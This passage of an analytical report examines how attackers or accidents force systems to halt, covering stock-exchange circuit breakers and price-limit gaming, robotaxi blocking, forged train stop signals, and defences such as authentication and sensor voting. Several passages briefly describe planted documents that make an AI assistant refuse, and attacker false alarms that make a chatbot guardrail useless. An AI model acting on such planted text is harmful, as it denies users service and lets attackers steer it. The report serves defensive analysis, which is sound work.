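Some researchers found no magnet effect. Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek (1998) compared futures on the same Japanese share index in Osaka, which had strict price limits, and in Singapore, where the limits were looser. If limits attracted prices, Osaka's prices should have moved away from Singapore's as they neared the limit, but they did not. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found none in Spain either, where a stock that reached its limit went into a short auction instead of a full halt. Perhaps this is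 because traders have little reason to fear a pause of a few minutes, whereas in the model of Chen and his co-authors the market stays closed for the rest of the day.

### China's breaker lasted four days

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a year of extreme price movements. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day.

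On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached both thresholds. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first to the second in only seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session, including the halt, lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

This looks like a strong magnet effect, and the thresholds were badly placed to prevent one. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so at once. In the United States, the gap between the first two thresholds is six points, and the second triggers only another short halt. Chen told Vereckey that China should have allowed larger movements than the United States, because its share prices normally vary more. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences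 of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the breakers did not stabilise the market, but delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility and speculation.

But the breaker can't explain all of the selling. Investors were already worried about the economy and the falling currency, and the CSI 300 closed about 5 percent down on 11 January and about 6 percent down on 26 January, when no breaker was in force. On the two days the breaker halted trading, the market would probably have fallen anyway, but the rule made those days much shorter and more frightening.

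The 2017 draft describes a similar experience in the United States on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point drop in the Dow, about 4.5 percent, stopped trading for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of the reopening, prices fell to the next threshold and the market closed early. It stabilised the following day. Regulators later replaced the point thresholds with much wider percentage thresholds, and the breaker did not trip again until March 2020, when it stopped the market four times in ten days. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly before those halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them, which would make them false positives.

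The investors who sold before the Chinese halts were presumably trying to protect their savings, and their combined selling could trigger a halt without anyone planning it.

### Pushing a stock to its daily limit

Some investors seem to push stocks towards a daily price limit on purpose. Chinese exchanges restrict how far a stock's price can move in a day, normally to 10 percent in either direction. Trading can continue within that range, so reaching the limit isn't strictly a halt, but someone willing to pay more than the upper limit has to wait until the next day.

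*Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) studied trading accounts on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2015. (Ting Chen, the first author, is not the Hui Chen of the circuit-breaker model.) Ordinary stocks closed at their upper price limit 21,005 times in those years, and about 2 percent of stocks did so on an average day.

Suppose good news justifies a rise of 8 percent, but nobody is sure of the exact figure. If speculators push the stock up to its 10 percent limit by the close, other investors may assume that only the limit kept it from rising further. They will pay more the next morning, and the speculators can sell to them. The strategy depends on closing exactly at the limit, because after a rise of 9.5 percent, investors have no reason to think the limit held the price back.

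The trading records fit this account. Investors with average balances above 10 million yuan tended to buy on the day a stock hit its upper limit and sell the next day, while small and medium investors tended to do the opposite. Prices kept rising the next day, mostly at the opening, and later fell back, more so when the large investors had bought more. This next-day rise did not appear after days when a stock had gained just under 10 percent.

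There is fairly convincing evidence that the limit itself attracts large investors, and that they weren't just good at spotting stocks others were about to chase. The researchers looked at 119 troubled companies whose limit dropped from 10 to 5 percent when the exchange gave them a special status. Investors could usually see this coming two or three months ahead, so the companies' troubles were already known while the old limit still applied. Large investors started buying at the 5 percent limit and selling the next day only after the limit had changed.

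The study tracks groups of accounts, so it can't show that any particular investor manipulated a price. The investors don't need to conspire, because they can all see from a large rise during the day which stock to buy. *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017), a shorter account of the results, argues that this buying produces the magnet effect. If so, part of the effect comes from people who hope the price will reach the limit, rather than from people who fear it will. But these buyers want to profit from the limit and have no interest in stopping anyone else from trading.

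### False news and false orders

Several people have faced legal action over deceptions that were followed by a trading halt. In August 2000, Mark Jakob, who had lost money betting against the technology company Emulex, sent out a false press release saying its chief executive had resigned. The shares lost about 60 percent of their value within minutes, and Nasdaq halted trading. Jakob made about $240,000 and went to prison. In 2015, the SEC accused James Craig, a Scottish trader, of posting false tweets in 2013 under the names of well-known research firms. One company's shares fell 28 percent before Nasdaq halted trading. Craig had tried to profit from the price swings but largely failed.

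A halt works against this kind of fraud, because the fraudster needs other people to keep trading at the wrong price and the halt gives the company time to deny the story.

Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which in markets means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. The orders make it look as if many people want to sell, and other traders react. US authorities linked his orders to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. During the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

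Sarao's part in the crash is disputed. An official US report in 2010 emphasised a very large sale by an investment company, and Sarao switched off his main program a few minutes before the pause. In any case, he was trying to profit from small price movements, which a pause did not help him do.

In all three cases, the halt either hindered the scheme or had nothing to do with it. The New Zealand attackers are more likely to have wanted a halt, since a closed market would have put more pressure on NZX to pay, but this is a guess about their intentions.

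### Why a car is easier to stop

Anyone who tries to trip a circuit breaker by trading has to put money at risk, whereas someone who blocks a robotaxi can usually walk away at no cost. Suppose a trader sells $10 million worth of a stock, pushing its price from $100 to $95 and receiving an average of $97.50 a share. Trading pauses for five minutes, other investors see no reason for the fall, and the price returns to $100. Buying the shares back then costs about $256,000 more than the sale brought in, even if the purchases don't push the price up further. That is more than $50,000 for each minute of the pause, during which every other stock kept trading.

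Halting trading in a small company's stock would be much cheaper, but few people would notice. Halting the whole US market would be far more expensive. If a company that makes up 5 percent of the S&P 500 lost a tenth of its value, the index would fall by only half a percent. The attacker would have to push down the prices of many stocks, or of the futures that track them, while other investors bought whatever had become cheap. This might be feasible on a day when the index had already fallen 6.5 percent, but then it would be hard to tell whether the attacker had made any difference.

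Traders can also be traced, because brokers have to identify their customers and exchanges keep records of orders, including cancelled ones. Criminals can get around this by breaking into other people's brokerage accounts, which also lets them risk someone else's money, but this takes more preparation than stopping a driverless car with a traffic cone.

Exchanges watch for suspicious trading as it happens. The FMA's *Market Operator Obligations Review* (2021) says that NZX's surveillance team investigates alerts raised by software and refers possible misconduct to the regulator. In May and June 2020, up to about 77 percent of the team was monitoring alerts in real time, work that had previously taken about 25 percent of its analysts' time. The team later adjusted the software, partly to reduce false alarms. Surveillance teams therefore have the least spare capacity when markets are volatile,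 which is also when a circuit breaker is easiest to trip.

The people who attacked NZX's website faced none of these obstacles. They didn't need a brokerage account or any money in the market, and surveillance software that looks for suspicious trades had nothing to detect.

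## How do the cost of stopping and physical exposure shape the risk?

How hard it is to halt a system helps explain which systems people stop. It explains much less about how severe the halt is, because the damage usually falls on someone other than the attacker.

### A simple model of the attacker and the loss

Someone who weighs up the consequences will trigger a halt when

*G* > *C* + *qF*

where *G* is what the halt is worth to the attacker, *C* the cost of triggering it, *q* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty. The cost of stopping, meaning everything lost because of the halt, is

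*L* = *T*(*o* + *u* + *e*) + *D*

where *T* is the length of the halt in hours, and *o*, *u* and *e* are the hourly costs to the operator, the users and everyone else. *D* is the danger the stopped state creates, or the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

Suppose someone holds a robotaxi in a traffic lane for half an hour. To use invented numbers, the company loses $60 an hour in fares and staff time, the passenger loses time worth $20 an hour, and the drivers stuck behind lose $200 an hour between them. Over the half hour, that comes to $140. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash doing $500,000 of harm adds an expected $50, for a total of $190. The company may bear little of this loss. In this example, it loses $30 plus whatever share of a crash it would be liable for. The other drivers' $100 is what economists call an externality, a cost to people who had no part in the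 transaction.

The attacker's gain, *G*, and the loss caused by the stop, *L*, can be almost unrelated. A prankster enjoys stopping a car just as much whether it blocks a delivery van or an ambulance, so getting stopped cars moving sooner would reduce the harm without doing much to deter pranksters. It should deter extortionists more, because their gain comes from the victim's loss. Protesters are somewhere in between, since they may want attention but not gridlock.

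The expected penalty for disrupting robotaxis, *qF*, seems low because protesters can stay anonymous and the police may need the company's cooperation to get footage.

An hourly rate is also a crude measure of harm. A 40-minute ambulance delay can be far more than twice as harmful as a 20-minute one, and the harm to Doug Fulop during the six minutes a man spent trying to break into his car had little to do with the value of his time.

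### Who can trigger the halt, and who pays

The table compares the main cases. The entries for cost and identification are rough judgements.

| What stops | Who can reach the trigger | Cost of triggering | Length of halt | Who pays | Danger while stopped | Can anyone identify the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robotaxi, blocked or coned | Anyone on the street | Almost none | Usually minutes | Passengers, other traffic, operator | Crashes, attacks on passengers, blocked ambulances | Sometimes, from video |
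| Many robotaxis at once | Anyone able to disrupt shared power, networks or company systems | Probably high | Hours, perhaps followed by months of suspension | Much of the city, operator, sometimes its rivals | The same, on many roads | Unknown, with no public case of a deliberate attack |
| AI assistant that reads planted text | Anyone who can post text where it will look | Low once the text exists | One answer, or until someone clears the history | Users and whoever runs it | Usually little, but a scanner may let malware through | Seldom |
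| Factory robot | Mostly employees | Almost none | Seconds to minutes | The company | Little, unless workers disable the sensor | Usually |
| Trains with an unauthenticated stop signal | Anyone within radio range who can imitate it | Low | Up to hours | Passengers, railway | Sudden braking | Sometimes |
| Stock exchange, through its website | Anyone who can send it enough traffic | Moderate | Hours | Investors, brokers, exchange | Investors cannot sell | Seldom |
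| One large stock, by trading | Anyone with an account and enough money | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Five minutes | Mostly the attacker | Little | Usually, through the broker |

Physical exposure is how easily strangers can get close enough to a system to trigger a halt, and robotaxis have by far the most. A factory robot stops just as readily, but few strangers get near it. However, an attacker who has to stand in the road can stop only one car at a time, in view of its cameras. Attackers can also plant a document or send a flood of internet traffic from another country, which can affect many users at once. High physical exposure therefore makes small disruptions easy, but large ones are more likely to come through something that many machines share.

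Easy access doesn't mean most people will abuse it. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots on crowded city streets, describes pedestrians continually letting the robots pass as a "courtesy". In one district, the researchers also saw people casually open the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants.

An operator can reduce its exposure by avoiding certain streets, but the detours take time even when nobody attacks. In Shah and Nagaraja's simulation of driverless deliveries, an attack on Beijing's most heavily used routes lengthened the average working day from about 4 hours to 11. When the vehicles avoided important roads, it rose to about 18. An operator can also promise customers longer delivery windows. In London, cutting late deliveries from 75 to 10 percent under the same kind of attack meant lengthening the average window by about five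 and a half hours.

### People who cannot leave or never chose to take part

Stopping a vehicle does more harm when a passenger is inside, and a harasser also gains more from it. Griffith mentions a 2024 video of three women screaming inside a robotaxi while vandals spray-painted it. Passengers can usually open the doors, but they would have to get out next to the person they want to escape. Passengers on a halted train are also stuck, but whoever sent the radio signal is probably not near them.

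Unlike passengers, people outside the vehicle didn't choose to take the ride, but they still have to accommodate it, mostly in small ways. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of videos of robots in public, describes the "accommodation work" people do around robots, such as clearing a space or adapting to their movements. When a self-driving car halts, other road users may also have to work out whether it is yielding to somebody.

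The harm to bystanders can also be much greater. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, in October 2025. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nobody had attacked the Waymo, but the crash shows that a stop in a bad place can quickly become dangerous and may hurt people in other vehicles.

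Staying still can be the wrong response even after a collision. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. A Cruise robotaxi made the opposite mistake in 2023. It stopped after another vehicle threw a woman into its path, but then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise accident.

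### Why a car keeps stopping when most alarms are false

An illustrative calculation shows why it usually makes sense for a car to keep stopping even after its designers know that people are tricking it.

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 moment out of 1,000, and the car's detector catches 99 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of safe moments. In 100,000 moments, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and gives about 100 false alarms. Only about half of this very accurate detector's alarms are correct, because hazards are rare.

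Now suppose attackers fake the signal in 1 of every 100 moments, and the fake always works. That adds 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 1,200 alarms, or about 8 percent, are real.

If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the cost of ignoring a real hazard and *S* the cost of a needless stop, then stopping is the better choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*S*

Without attackers, the car should stop if ignoring a hazard would cost at least about as much as a needless stop. With attackers, there are 1,100 needless stops for every 99 necessary ones, so the car should stop only if ignoring a hazard would cost more than about 11 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop costs $190, as in the invented example, that threshold is about $2,100. Hitting a person does far more harm than that, so the car should keep stopping.

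More bluffing doesn't change this much. If attackers faked the signal constantly, an alarm would carry no information, but there would still be a hazard 1 time in 1,000. Stopping would remain the better choice for any hazard that costs more than about $190,000, the cost of 1,000 needless stops. But the car would never move, so taking it off the road would make more sense. Even the milder attack multiplies needless stops by 11, so an attacker can ruin a service even though every decision to stop is correct.

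When less is at stake, false alarms can make it better to ignore every alarm. Suppose a chatbot's guardrail does five times as much harm by letting through a dangerous question as by blocking an innocent one. Blocking flagged questions is worthwhile in the first case, where half the alarms are real, but not in the second, where letting a dangerous question through would have to do more than 11 times as much harm to justify it. In the second case, the attacker has made the guardrail useless against dangerous questions too, much as repeated false stops can lead factory workers to bypass a sensor.

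Driving on can also be safer than stopping for a car on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous. If one needless stop in ten caused a crash as bad as the one it was supposed to prevent, the harm of that crash (*H*) would be only ten times the average harm of a needless stop (*S*), and a car under attack would do better to drive on.

The calculation treats all alarms alike, but real systems don't have to. Driving through a deceptive reflection from a mirror hurts nobody, while driving at a person who is bluffing is harmless only if they jump out of the way. The calculation also assumes that people bluff at the same rate whatever the car does, but they will probably bluff more if it always stops.

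### Millard-Ball's game of chicken

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to study this reaction, comparing how pedestrians deal with human drivers and with self-driving cars. An encounter at a crosswalk resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the car can keep going or yield. Each side would prefer to go first but would rather wait than collide.

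The pedestrian has much more to lose from a collision. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary he wrote for a planning website, Millard-Ball (2016) says that on most streets pedestrians invariably give way, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not paying attention. If a cautious computer replaces the driver, the pedestrian knows the car will stop, so the pedestrian crosses and the car waits.

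Suppose crossing in front of a car now saves a pedestrian ten seconds, and the pedestrian would give up a million seconds, about 12 days, to avoid being hit. Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. With human drivers, a few distracted ones are enough to raise the risk above that, so it makes sense to wait. If an autonomous car practically always stops, even a pedestrian who is neither reckless nor hostile to robots has a reason to cross.

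Millard-Ball considered three ways cities might develop. Pedestrians might take over the streets in dense neighbourhoods, leaving cars to drop people off at the edges. Governments might put up fences and fine people who cross illegally. Or, as Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains, people might keep driving themselves, because human drivers can still intimidate pedestrians and so travel faster. He didn't think pedestrian-dominated streets would necessarily be bad. Stops that delay a robotaxi company's cars can make the street more pleasant for pedestrians.

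Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assign numerical payoffs to a similar game between a cyclist and a car at a pedestrian crossing. In one solution, the cyclist always rides across in front of an automated car but yields to a human driver about 94 percent of the time. When they added a 15-point fine that was always imposed for crossing, the only stable outcome was for the cyclist to wait and the car to go.

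But the fine doesn't achieve this on its own, because Michieli and Badia also made waiting more attractive. The fine cuts the value of riding across in front of a stopping car from 20 points to 5, while their other change raises the value of waiting when the car also stops from 3 to 15. If waiting were still worth 3, the cyclist would do better to ride across whenever the car is going to stop. A fine that police impose only one time in ten would be even weaker, taking away just 1.5 points on average.

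California has moved away from such fines. Since 2023, its police have generally been allowed to stop people for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) traces the idea of jaywalking to an early twentieth-century car industry campaign to make pedestrians responsible for safety, and describes demographic disparities in how police enforce the law. Reviving enforcement to protect robotaxis would therefore burden people who don't use them.

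### Do the game's assumptions hold?

Autonomous cars don't always yield to pedestrians, although the game assumes they do. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he had taken one step into the road and then stopped to see what the cars would do. Waymo said that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion. A car that relies on such signals is harder to bluff from the kerb, but it may also fail to yield to someone who has the right of way and hesitates out of fear.

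The company can also make its cars less cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Such changes make a car harder to block with a parked vehicle, but not with a person standing directly in front of it.

Another assumption is that people can tell which cars are automated. Millard-Ball concedes in TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* that if they can't, the argument holds only when few human drivers are left. A robotaxi covered in sensors is easy to recognise, but on a road with several lanes, the next car may have a human driver. This is probably one reason San Francisco's pedestrians have not taken over its streets.

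### Do people take advantage of cautious vehicles?

*Majority of human drivers don't 'bully' autonomous vehicles* (Road Safety GB, 2017) describes an early British trial in which most drivers did not change their behaviour around automated vehicles, and concludes that they did not yet know enough about the vehicles to exploit them. Drivers may behave differently as they become more familiar with the vehicles. In one experiment summarised in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), drivers responded differently to automated vehicles only when they could recognise them by sight.

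More recent road data suggest that drivers do cut in closer to Waymos. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings from Waymo's sensors to compare 706 cut-ins in front of Waymos with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymos and 9.57 metres for human-driven vehicles. Among vehicles travelling at similar speeds, the difference was slightly smaller, at about 1.7 metres. But gaps under 5 metres were less common for Waymos (9.1 percent of cut-ins) than for human-driven vehicles (14.4 percent).

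Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may exploit the Waymo's caution on purpose, while others have learned that it brakes reliably and so need less room to feel safe. They take the higher speed of the vehicles cutting in as a sign of exploitation. This is weak evidence, because the median vehicle was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, and so pulling away from it, and drivers might cut in front of any slow car in the same way.

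Tests with pedestrians point in a similar direction, though they are more artificial. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each walked across the path of a small automated vehicle 20 times. At each step the vehicle went either fast or slow, and its chance of slowing rose as the two got closer but never reached certainty. When a collision was possible, the pedestrian went first 57 percent of the time.

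The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, much slower than walking pace, and a person on board could cut the power. It is therefore unsurprising that participants behaved as if a collision would be no worse than losing about three seconds. The person on board had to make an emergency stop in three of the 540 crossings. The pedestrians in those crossings said that they had been deliberately testing that person's reactions and would not have been so aggressive without the safeguard. These cases are few, but they fit Millard-Ball's argument well, since the pedestrians took a risk because they were confident that something would stop the vehicle.

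*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) reports that pedestrians waited less and stepped into the road at once when cars signalled that they had detected them and would stop. The paper also reports that people waited longer when some of the traffic came in groups of cars that would not stop.

Other experiments found more caution. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), over 90 percent of participants who crossed in front of a yielding car waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a virtual-reality study, some participants were more careful because they couldn't see a driver, while others were willing to cross without looking at the car. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), 54 people in virtual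 reality crossed more cautiously around automated trucks.

Many of these experiments don't properly test the game, because participants had no reason to be sure the car would stop. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that only 16 percent of the studies it covered had the car slow down in every trial. Virtual reality may also make people look more careful than they are. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the critical gap, roughly the shortest gap in traffic that people will accept, was 7 seconds in virtual reality and about 5 seconds on a real street.

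Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of Millard-Ball's prediction. People take small advantages when they are confident a vehicle will give way, but most don't set out to block it. A robotaxi company can probably tolerate some bold pedestrians and people crossing in shorter gaps. The few people who stop its cars on purpose are a separate problem, because passengers are exposed to them even if most pedestrians are considerate.

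### What does caution buy?

The strongest argument for putting up with these stops is the robotaxis' safety record. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 841 fewer. It puts the reduction at 95 percent for crashes causing serious injury or death and 93 percent for those injuring pedestrians. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported the comparison in Fortune a week after California barred the cars from its freeways.

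Independent researchers have found a similar benefit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The study found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

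In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that the question was still open. The institute's study, published that July, makes that position harder to defend for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, but it provides little evidence about other companies, most of which don't publish the miles they drive.

But the 82 percent doesn't isolate the benefit of caution. A Waymo also never gets drunk or looks at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including impaired ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The comparison covers surface streets and does not adjust for time of day. Crashes are generally milder on slower streets, and Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's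 study happened on streets with limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

Caution may prevent some types of crash more than others. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent lower than the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent lower. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. A car that stops readily should be good at avoiding collisions in front of it, but it can't do much about the driver behind. Even so, caution doesn't appear to have made rear-end injury crashes more common overall, since Waymo's rate is still well below the human one. Griffith mentions an older study, from 2023, that found self-driving cars twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, a result Waymo disputed with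 its own data.

Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and 24 of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In crashes where the Waymo may have made a mistake, it had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In one case, it had stopped because it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

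Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human drivers' crashes don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the pickup truck that fell from the freeway. The comparison also omits late ambulances, trapped passengers and lost time, so the figure people use to defend stopping leaves out most of the harm that stopping causes.

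Waymo's cars would be harder to block if they pushed past people more readily, but nobody outside the company can say how many more people they would injure. The cars had 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark for human drivers. If extra caution accounts for a tenth of that difference, and it could easily account for much more, giving it up would mean about nine more such crashes over the same distance.

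Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past. But if Waymo published the dates on which it made its cars more assertive, researchers could compare injuries and blocked cars before and after each change.

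## Which defences work without making the system less safe?

No single defence protects against every way of forcing a stop. Most also carry some risk, because a system that is harder to trick into stopping may be slower to stop for a real danger.

### Checking who sent a stop command

The forged signals that halted trains in Poland worked because the receivers couldn't check who had sent them. The usual remedy is a message authentication code, a short code that the sender computes from the command, a running counter and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone without the key can't produce a matching code, and a recording of an old command fails because its counter is out of date.

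Authentication is a well-established technique, but it protects only against forged commands. If a train brakes whenever it loses its radio link, an attacker can still stop it by jamming the link. Keys can also fail. If a driver sees a landslide but the key in his radio has expired, the trains behind him may get no warning. Designers have to decide whether a train should brake for a command that fails the check. Braking would let forged commands stop the train, but ignoring the command could mean missing a genuine warning.

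For the same reason, nobody should have to log in to press an emergency stop. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a roller can't type a code, and the person nearest the button may be a visitor. It makes sense to require more proof of identity for commands that affect more machines. A stop button on a machine affects only that machine and has to be pressed in person, whereas a message that stops a thousand cars can come from anywhere, so its sender should have to prove who they are. Some German trains use another compromise, in which any passenger can pull the emergency handle but the driver can delay the stop until the train is out of a tunnel.

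According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), new state rules let local emergency officials declare an area off limits by electronic message, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. A forged message could empty a district of robotaxis, and two minutes leaves companies little time to confirm the message by phone.

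Signals given on the street are harder to authenticate. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British proposal for guidance on the UN's automated driving rules. Under the proposal, a car needs some way to detect and respond to instructions from police and other road-safety agents. These may come as lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs, all of which a stranger can imitate. The proposal also allows manufacturers to rely on remote staff or let the officer drive. A remote assistant might notice that a supposed officer has no uniform, but checking would take time.

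### Making sensors agree

A car is harder to fool with a false obstacle if it stops only when independent sensors agree. Suppose the sensors' errors are unrelated, and each sensor misses 1 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of safe moments. The last column shows how often the car stops in safe moments if an attacker can make one sensor always report a hazard.

| The car stops when a hazard is reported by | Hazards missed | Needless stops, no attack | Needless stops, one sensor fooled |
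|---|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor | 1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |

Requiring both of two sensors to agree nearly eliminates needless stops, but the car misses about 200 times as many hazards as one that stops for either. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree works much better, and chemical plants often use this rule in their shutdown systems. The rule is less reliable in practice than in the table, because fog can impair a camera and a lidar together. An attacker can also blind one of the three sensors, so that the car needs both of the others to agree and misses 1.99 percent of hazards.

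Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an obstacle can also delay braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds. If braking immediately at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it just short of a pedestrian, a 0.3-second delay means it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. A filter that recognises mirror reflections from the lidar data doesn't have to wait for another sensor, but it still has to avoid removing real obstacles.

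### Slowing down, pulling over or doing less

A car can start slowing at the first sign of a hazard and brake hard only once a second sensor agrees. With the same braking, it needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 4 metres from 25 km/h, so slowing down gives it more time to check. This should help against false obstacles and boxes beside the lane. An attacker could still delay traffic, though, and sudden slowing could cause a rear-end collision.

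Pulling over makes a halt less disruptive, whatever triggered it, if the car can still move. But a Waymo that pulled over in San Francisco in April 2024 helped block a freeway ramp, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The car was returning to its depot, and its only other route used the freeway, where Waymo then drove only with a human at the wheel. It left the traffic lane and stopped in a coned-off area, and five other Waymos and several human drivers followed it in. Waymo sent roadside staff, and the lanes were clear within half an hour.

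The first Waymo had moved out of the traffic lane, as Smith recommends, but it stopped in a bad place. Pulling over can also injure someone, as the 2023 Cruise accident showed. A car therefore needs a reliable view of its surroundings before it moves aside, and it may not have one if it is stopping because a sensor failed.

When a planted document makes an AI assistant refuse a question, the assistant could offer a reduced service by retrying the question with each document left out in turn and telling the user if leaving one out produced an answer. With five documents, this would take up to five more attempts. The method would fail if an attacker planted two documents that could each cause a refusal, and it might discard a document containing a genuine warning.

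### Ending the halt sooner

Ending a stop automatically after a set time suits a stock exchange, where the pause itself is the protection, but not a factory robot, because a worker may still be in its cell. For robots and cars, reaching the time limit should instead trigger a check by a person or another sensor.

Who may release a stopped system also matters. California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies to let emergency officials move a driverless car or have it moved, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's new regulations also require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one call to Waymo's hotline lasted 53 minutes. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

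These powers help with any kind of halt, including one caused by a traffic cone placed on the car, but a control that lets a firefighter move a car could also help a thief steal it. Staff who must answer a phone line within 30 seconds need a way to recognise callers pretending to be police.

Remote staff may also lack the power to release a car. Smith speculates that Waymo's cars may have rejected everything their remote assistants recommended during the blackout, which is plausible. If the planner classifies every path as blocked, telling it the road is clear won't help unless the assistant can overrule it. An assistant with that power could free a car stuck between two cardboard boxes, but could also send it into something the camera doesn't show. Limiting an overruled car to walking pace would reduce the harm from such mistakes.

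### Removing needless dependencies

New Zealand's stock exchange kept trading through later attacks once companies had another way to publish announcements. Waymo has reduced its cars' need for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Both changes help protect a system when something it needs is cut off, whether by an attacker or by accident.

Designers can consider each thing the system depends on and ask what would go wrong if the system continued without it. A car can't drive safely without brakes, but it could probably use its own sensors to reach the kerb without a mobile connection. However, nobody can stop a disconnected car remotely, and AB 1777 requires that a remote operator be able to immobilise a driverless car. A reasonable compromise would be to let a disconnected car drive only as far as the nearest safe stopping place.

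Someone also has to secure and test each backup, and it may still fail when needed, as the Tokyo Stock Exchange's did in 2020. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. They want local officials involved because these officials often know the problems best but have little power over the companies.

### Keeping strangers' words away from the stop decision

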